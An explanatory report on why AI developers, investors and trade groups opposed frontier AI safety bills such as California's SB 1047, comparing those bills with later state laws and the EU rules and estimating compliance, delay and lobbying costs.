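# Why AI companies opposed frontier AI safety bills

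## The bills and who opposed them

Frontier AI safety bills are laws and proposed laws meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, from the most capable AI models. Since 2024, AI developers, their investors and technology trade associations have fought several of them. The largest fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and the European Union has begun to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models. Opponents gave many reasons, including the cost of compliance, exposure to lawsuits, vague wording, damage to openly released models and competition with China. How far those reasons explain the opposition depends on what the laws would have required and who would have had to comply.

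### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute as a proxy. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, which a developer knows before training begins. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still use that number as their reference point. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. American bills usually add a financial threshold. SB 1047 covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and the later state laws impose most duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

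Legislators singled these models out because they expected them to pose the gravest dangers. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) warn of AI that could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or that has "cyber-offensive capabilities". A high threshold also spares universities and small firms. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, with about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The thresholds are a rough proxy for danger, though, because more efficient training can put similar abilities into a smaller model, and revenue does not measure danger at all.

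### Terms that recur in every bill

A safety framework, which SB 1047 called a safety and security protocol, is a developer's written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. Some companies wrote such plans before any law required them. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) notes that the European version mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had but adds detail, such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. A legal duty to have a framework can therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the developer chooses the framework's contents or the state can find them inadequate.

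In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets the law or its own framework. SB 1047 would have given auditors unredacted documents every year and required them to list any violations, assess the company's internal controls and sign a report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. In an external model evaluation, by contrast, outsiders test the model itself. The EU's Code of Practice calls for external evaluations but, as CSIS explains, excuses a provider whose model is similar to one already judged safe, or who cannot find qualified evaluators.

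Reasonable care comes from the law of negligence and means the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances. It is a standard, so a court may have to decide after the event whether a developer met it. SB 1047 named four considerations for that judgement, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
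- the rigour with which the developer investigated and managed the risks

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall those copies or switch them off. SB 1047's shutdown duty therefore covered only models and copies under the developer's control. Its other safety duties also covered "derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become a developer with duties of their own.

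Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. SB 1047 included a provision that it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. A federal statute could also preempt its successors, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to pass one. States can similarly preempt local laws, and California and Illinois both bar local governments from regulating frontier AI.

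### SB 1047 in 2024

The industry asked for regulation in the year before the bill. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, the EU rewrote its draft AI Act to cover them, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model of similar expected performance, regardless of training cost. Developers who could rule out hazardous capabilities before training would have been exempt from most of the duties. Other developers would have had to adopt safeguards and certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division of the state government.

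The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. By a June hearing, the bill included the $100 million floor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a version that still had the division and required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. From 2028, that version also required a certificate from an accredited auditor before a model could be released. Amendments in August softened the standard to reasonable care and dropped the division.

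The version the legislature passed still imposed requirements before training, before release, and after release. Before training, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to fully shut down the model, and a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. After release, the developer had to undergo annual audits, provide an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

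Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, and other similarly serious harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

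Under the bill, California's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the bill set no such condition for injunctions. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting among other things that it regulated models by size and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

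### The European rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two months before the veto. Its chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models requires every provider to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. This class includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The Code's drafters wanted its strictest chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time. Prović, an officer at the EU's AI Office, counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025.

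The Act states these duties broadly. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, explains them in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign.

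The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to penalise violations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act's *Article 101* is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

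These dates are easy to confuse with those for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education or biometrics. The EU has postponed the rules for those uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), but the GPAI timetable did not change. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

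### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on what should come next. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators had by then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the SB 1047 controversy. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the text of SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

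All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. None requires a shutdown capability. They define catastrophic risk, more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard. All three states let a developer comply through a designated federal standard instead, but Illinois accepts such a standard only if its audits are at least as rigorous as the state's own.

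| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations or of similar performance; large computing clusters | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt a protocol, safeguards and shutdown capability; certify compliance yearly | Attorney general: penalties of 10%, then 30%, of development cost; court-ordered shutdown or deletion | Replaced by later versions |
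| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or of large fine-tunes; clusters; auditors | Protocol and shutdown capability; reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit from 2026; incident reports in 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Attorney general: penalties of 10%, then 30%, of compute cost after harm or imminent threat; injunctions; damages | Dead: Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
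| EU AI Act, GPAI chapter, with Code of Practice | All GPAI providers; extra duties for models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | Commission: information requests, model access, market withdrawal, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
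| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; whistleblower protection | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | As in California | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk; ownership disclosure | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million; new oversight office | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
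| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and an anonymous internal reporting channel | Attorney general: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

The reporting period for Illinois is less certain than the rest of the table. CSIS gives it as 15 days, the same as California's, but Davis Wright Tremaine, describing the bill as it went to the governor, gives 72 hours.

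SB 1047 was stricter than the European rules in some ways and looser in others. The EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and their fines can be far larger. SB 1047 went further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. CSIS says EU legislators never considered either measure.

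### Who opposed SB 1047 and who supported it

Opposition reached well beyond the companies the bill would have regulated, and the frontier developers did not all take the same side. The main opponents in the summer of 2024 were these:

- Among frontier developers, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.
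- Meta, the largest American developer of open-weight models, wrote that the bill would deter open releases by making developers answerable for what others did with their models.
- Two investors led the opposition from venture capital. Andreessen Horowitz ran a public campaign against the bill, and the startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders who feared for startups and open-source software.
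- The trade associations against it included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all of which the Assembly committee recorded as opponents in June.
- Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".
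- Some prominent academics opposed it too, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the expert group that Newsom appointed.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, mainly to end pre-harm enforcement, the power to penalise a developer for poor precautions before anything has gone wrong. After the August amendments its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

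The supporters were fewer in industry:

- Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.
- The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it as a minimum for managing severe risks.
- Elon Musk, who runs the frontier developer xAI, said that California should probably pass it.
- More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of them at companies that opposed the bill, asked Newsom to sign.

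The Assembly committee's analysis agreed with supporters about the burden, calling the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and largely matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The same disagreement arose in New York the next year, when IBM and Meta objected that the RAISE Act would put unworkable burdens on small developers, according to the news site PYMNTS. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models.

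## What compliance would have cost

The Assembly committee that called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" did not estimate their cost. Any estimate has to separate direct compliance cost from delay cost. Direct compliance cost is the money and staff time a developer spends to meet a rule, for example on tests, audits and reports. Delay cost is the revenue or competitive position a developer loses because a rule holds up a training run or a release. Analysts have mostly estimated direct cost, and their estimates are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Delay could cost far more, but any estimate of it depends on a guess about how long the delay would last.

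### An estimate for the European draft

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, while EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have put binding duties on every provider of a foundation model. It used this version because it was the strictest then under negotiation, which made the estimate something like an upper bound. It counted only the costs that the article would add to a developer's existing work, grouped under three headings.

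The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations would require five extra staff on San Francisco salaries. Three were operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year each. The other two were researchers who attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. They were paid €424,906 each, the highest salary The Future Society could find in Anthropic's job advertisements. The team would work for three months on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 5.33 months and cost about €644,000.

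The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take three months and cost the developer roughly €216,000. That covers 30 expert-days at $3,000 each, a flat fee of €30,000, and the time of one and a half of the developer's own staff. The group also assumed a 90 percent chance that a model of this size would fail the first time and need a second evaluation, which raised the expected cost to about €410,000.

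The Future Society estimated that documentation and a quality management system (the written procedures a company uses to check its own compliance) would cost €360,000, regardless of the model's size. It adapted this figure from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered high-risk AI systems.

| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documents and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
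|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

(The items in the first row add up to 1.36 percent; The Future Society printed 1.34.)

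Compliance costs are a smaller share of the investment in larger models because hardware spending rises in proportion to compute, while compliance costs rise slowly or not at all. Rules like these therefore burden small developers most. The estimate probably understates that effect because it assumes a yearly payroll of €41 million for every model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. Few startups that train a 10²⁴ model would spend that much. Leaving wages out of the investment raises the share for the smallest model to 4.3 percent. SB 1047 and the state laws that followed addressed this by exempting small developers from most or all of their duties.

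The estimate has other weaknesses. Article 28b never became law, and the final Act has a different list of duties. The Future Society also did not estimate the cost of several of the article's requirements, including data governance, cybersecurity and a summary of copyrighted training data. The organisation also wanted strict rules. In the same document, it recommended "more stringent binding requirements" than the negotiators were considering, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed it among SB 1047's supporters. The salaries and failure rate it used do not look like the choices of an advocate trying to get a low number, but the denominator is more open to question.

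### The same costs against a $100 million training run

About 97 percent of the €1.99 billion is hardware. The Future Society assumed that the developer buys all its chips and networking equipment outright, and charged the whole purchase to one model. In practice, developers later use the same chips to train other models and serve customers. The Future Society ignored the chips' remaining value, arguing that capital is what limits frontier developers.

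SB 1047 measured cost differently, by the average cloud price of the computing power. Assuming round figures of 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip and a rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. That is less than a tenth of The Future Society's figure for the same amount of compute.

The Future Society's compliance cost estimate of €1.41 million is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate it used. For a $100 million training run, the least a covered model could cost under SB 1047, compliance would equal 1.5 percent of the training cost instead of 0.07 percent. If the true compliance cost were ten times higher, the share would be 15 percent.

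The European estimate could be too low by a factor of ten. It doesn't cover SB 1047's requirements for protection of the model against theft, a shutdown capability and yearly audits, and security against a well-funded attacker could be expensive. Fifteen percent would matter to a developer that spent $100 million on a model and little on anything else, but hardly any frontier developer fits that description. OpenAI already spent more than $400 million on computing and data in 2022, according to the reports that The Future Society relied on.

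### What the opponents' study measured

In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against SB 1047, promoted a study that supported its position. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state because of the bill. It follows this conclusion with data on the size of those industries. California had 32 of the 50 AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, and startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the world total. Encina did not estimate what a developer would spend on a protocol, a test or an audit, how many companies the bill would cover, or how many would move. It acknowledged that the potential loss was difficult to quantify.

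Some of the figures measure much more than AI. The 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages are for a federal industry category covering research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. That category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a lot of research unrelated to AI. The study also reports that California's capital gains tax receipts grew from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, and acknowledges that only part of the growth came from AI companies. It gives the growth as 32 percent when it is 132 percent, and CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* repeated the error.

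Encina connects the bill to an exodus by arguing that startups could not be sure they fell below the $100 million threshold, because the bill left open whether data, salaries and earlier training runs counted. Encina took these questions from an interview that Andreessen Horowitz had published in June. The version before the Assembly committee that month already answered two of them, since it counted only computing power at cloud prices, not salaries or data purchases. The question about earlier training runs was fairer. Encina also worried that no developer could vouch for a model whose safeguards researchers knew how to break, but this concerns the legal standard rather than the cost of meeting it.

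The study is evidence of how much California stood to lose if AI companies left, but it gives no reason to think that compliance costs of any particular size would make them leave.

### Later estimates, in hours and in state budgets

Critics of later bills did try to estimate the work of complying. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. At the time, the bill required outside audits and five years of record-keeping and banned deploying unreasonably risky models, so it was much closer to SB 1047 than the final New York law was. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart took the first-year range to mean roughly one full-time employee.

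The method is weak because the estimate comes from a language model's reading of the statute, not from records of what companies actually spent. The hours also leave out auditors' fees. Still, the result is interesting because it comes from an opponent. Even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in Rinehart's earlier work, 2,810 hours cost $1.1 million. The Future Society, on the other side of the debate, reached a figure in the same range by a different method.

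Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes the department's forecast that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all objected that the forecast was far too low. The chief executive of a crypto payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. If that is right, the department greatly underestimated the hours, but a year of compliance would still have cost less than one percent of a $100 million training run.

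California's legislative fiscal analyses are of little help in estimating developers' costs, because they cover costs to the state. For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Justice Department to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year. That version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the same state costs for the final text, again with no figure for developers. The bill's sponsors told the Senate that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

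The way the law works partly supports that. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer doesn't need to write a separate transparency report if it already discloses the required information in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. The extra work is then mostly legal review, incident reporting and keeping the framework up to date. Anthropic described following its own framework as a reasonable burden.

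Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, made a similar case for the European Code of Practice. They argued that only a handful of companies faced its strictest chapter and that many of those had already published safety frameworks. They added that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. Both writers supported the rules, and neither offered a cost figure. The forum was also commenting on an earlier draft. Their argument still affects how to read any total cost, because a developer that already runs the required tests pays only for what the law adds, while a newcomer without a safety team would pay for everything.

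Some estimates for the AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000. These apply to AI systems in general, such as a hiring tool that the Act classes as high-risk. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models. A few hundred thousand euros can be a large part of the budget for a hiring tool but is negligible for a frontier model.

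The Future Society budgeted three months and €216,000 for one evaluation, but a recent one took much less. In September 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR worked unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. However, METR examined only how well the model could carry out AI research and development, and called its work preliminary. An evaluation that covered every catastrophic risk, at market rates, would cost more. The Future Society had warned that the prices of academic and non-profit evaluators were no guide to prices in a mature market.

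Some proposals would also make developers fund the regulator. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let its Frontier Model Division collect fees to cover its own costs. A ballot initiative proposed for California in 2026 would create an AI safety commission, which the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies it regulated would generally pay for it through assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A company that earned $5 billion in the state could owe $25 million a year, about sixteen times The Future Society's figure, in addition to the cost of testing.

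### Training budgets and the compute threshold

The cost of a single frontier model is hard to pin down. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported the best-known low figure, less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that this leaves out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned. They would count everything technical that a developer spends on a project, including discarded runs and the generation of training data. They would leave out open models and data that the developer gets free from others. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing cannot push a developer over a legal threshold. The Frontier Model Forum preferred a narrower count that omits discarded branches. The wider count gives a higher training cost, so compliance is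 a smaller share of it.

The sponsors of SB 53 described the companies it covers as spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training. Compliance costs could also be compared with revenue, since most duties in the state laws begin at $500 million a year. The table below compares The Future Society's compliance cost for a 10²⁶ model, and ten times that cost, with several budgets.

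| Budget | At $1.5 million | At $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million training run, the floor in SB 1047 | 1.5% | 15% |
| $500 million yearly revenue, the floor in the state laws | 0.3% | 3% |
| $1 billion training run | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| $2.15 billion investment, as in The Future Society's estimate | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| $50 billion yearly revenue | 0.003% | 0.03% |

However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, many used "considerably less", and the operation count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, noted that since the claim covers only "most" of the models,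 Anthropic's largest could still have exceeded that figure.

More efficient training is a problem for laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that this was roughly ten times the compute used to train the most advanced models then in existence, and it expected future models to exceed it. Instead, Anthropic used more efficient training to build far stronger models below the threshold. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on a developer for such a model, and so no compliance cost. SB 53 is a little more robust, because a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, with duties such as whistleblower protection. But the company's framework and transparency reports only have to cover its models above the threshold. This is also true in New York, whose law uses the same definition of a frontier model,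 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The committee thought that a 10²⁵ model might one day be capable of critical harm, and its version of SB 1047 would have let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. Only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor. Under the rental assumptions above, a drop of less than a third in the price of computing would have been enough to bring a 10²⁶ model below that floor, and the bill would no longer have covered it. The European threshold of 10²⁵ should cover more of the current models.

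So far, little evidence supports the opponents' fear that thresholds would cover more and more startups. Encina warned in 2024 that growing computing power would bring "many more models" under SB 1047. Two years later, a company at the frontier could keep most of its releases below the threshold.

### What a delay would cost

All these estimates include the cost of the work but omit the cost of delay. The Future Society assumed that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need 5.33 months of extra internal evaluation and three months of external evaluation, but it counted only staff costs and fees. If the developer had to delay releasing a finished model until the evaluations were done, wages would be a trivial part of the loss.

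A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue makes about $4.2 billion a month. If a rule delayed a new model by one month, and 5 percent of that month's revenue depended on having the model out, the developer would lose about $208 million. That is more than a hundred times the direct cost of $1.5 million, and would still be almost fourteen times the direct cost if The Future Society's estimate were ten times too low. At the same rate, a delay of less than six hours would cost as much as all the evaluations and paperwork.

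The 5 percent is an assumption, and the answer moves with it:

| Length of delay | 1% of revenue affected | 5% affected | 20% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $10 million | $48 million | $192 million |
| One month | $42 million | $208 million | $833 million |
| Three months | $125 million | $625 million | $2.5 billion |

These are losses of revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the developer also saves the cost of running the model for those customers. Some customers would just buy a month later. A rule that slows every frontier developer equally does less harm to each than a delay that hits only one of them. But a developer that loses a large customer to a faster rival may lose that customer for years, which a monthly figure leaves out.

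It is harder to estimate how much delay the bills would have caused. Frontier developers already test their models before release, so only the additional waiting counts, and much of the testing can happen during training or while engineers prepare the product. The loss in this example would be about $1.7 billion if all 8.33 months of The Future Society's evaluations ran one after another once training ended, and zero if they all ran alongside existing work. The Future Society did not say which schedule it had in mind.

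In a May 2024 letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a coalition of trade associations objected that SB 1047 required a "positive safety determination" before training could begin. The concern about timing was real, but a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model under the bill's other safeguards. The auditor's certificate in the June version was a stricter requirement, since a shortage of accredited auditors could have delayed a launch. The version that passed replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which did not have to take place before a finished model was released to customers. That version set no waiting period and required no state approval.

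The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A delay under this ban could last indefinitely, and The Future Society's method cannot estimate the cost because it assumes that every model passes its second evaluation. A one percent chance of having to abandon a model that cost $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, nearly seven times the direct cost, without counting lost sales. A developer confident in its own tests would put the chance far lower, but the judgement would not have been the developer's alone, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. The later state laws have no such ban. Their transparency reports are due when the model comes out, and a developer can write one while it finishes testing.

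## Why companies fight rules that are cheap to follow

If a frontier safety bill would have cost a developer about $1.5 million in tests and paperwork, saving that money was a poor reason to fight it. But a bill can also cause much larger losses, and a company can estimate most of them only by guessing what courts, officials and later legislatures will do.

### The burden a company expects

A simple identity adds up what a company expects a bill to cost it:

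expected burden = direct compliance cost + delay cost + expected liability + cost of uncertainty + precedent cost − gains

Each term counts only what the bill would add to the company's existing situation.

- Direct compliance cost and delay cost are the costs of the work and of the waiting, as estimated above.
- Expected liability is the damages, penalties and legal fees the bill could bring, each multiplied by its probability.
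- The cost of uncertainty comes from not knowing how officials will use their discretion. A company may pay lawyers to prepare for several readings of a vague clause, or take precautions that the regulator turns out not to want.
- Precedent cost is the loss the company expects because one rule makes later, stricter rules more likely.
- Gains include legal certainty, public trust and any burdens that fall harder on rivals.

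The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show that a company was right to oppose anything. It also makes it easy to count the same loss twice. For example, if a company holds back a product while waiting for official guidance, the lost sales belong under either delay or uncertainty, not both.

### When a campaign is worth its price

A company that wants to maximise its profits will campaign against a bill if:

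change in the bill's chances × expected burden > cost of the campaign

Suppose a company believes a campaign against a bill can cut its chances of becoming law from 60 to 50 percent. The campaign is worth up to $150,000 if the bill's burden on the company is $1.5 million, and up to $10 million if the burden is $100 million. The value of a campaign to weaken a bill is the probability of passage multiplied by the reduction in the burden.

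Signing someone else's letter takes almost no effort, so a signature is weak evidence that a company expects a large burden from a bill. A long and expensive campaign is better evidence, although a company that already employs lobbyists can have them work on one more bill at little extra cost.

A campaign is harder to fund when many people share its benefit. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): people gain from a political victory whether or not they helped pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups with large individual stakes overcome this problem more easily than large groups with small ones. Imagine five developers who each expect a bill to cost them $20 million, and a $5 million campaign that would cut the bill's chances of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign is worth only $2 million to each developer,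 so none would pay for it alone, but it is worth $10 million to the five together, and a trade association can collect $1 million from each. Suppose the same bill would also spare each of 39 million Californians an expected loss of $10. Their combined stake is $390 million, nearly four times the developers', but a ten-point change in the bill's chances is worth only $1 to each of them.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they have a lot at stake, so Olson's argument predicts that they will organise well. It does not predict which part of a bill they will object to, or whether they will object at all, since a small industry can organise just as well to obtain a rule as to block one.

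### Regulation that companies want

Much of the economics of regulation is about why companies support it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them, and that those rules work mainly to their benefit. He thought the most valuable benefit was often control over who could enter the market. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a licence keeps them out. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. OpenAI's call for licences in 2023 fits this theory better than its opposition to SB 1047 does.

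Stigler treated rules that hurt an industry as exceptions, and attributed them to the political strength of other groups. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete at the time.

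Stigler argued that regulation has drawbacks even for the industry it favours. Small firms gain more influence than their market share would give them, procedures take time, and outsiders get a say in the industry's decisions. Federal reviews made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state, partly because of delay. A company might therefore want a rule that keeps out its rivals but still fear the agency that would enforce it.

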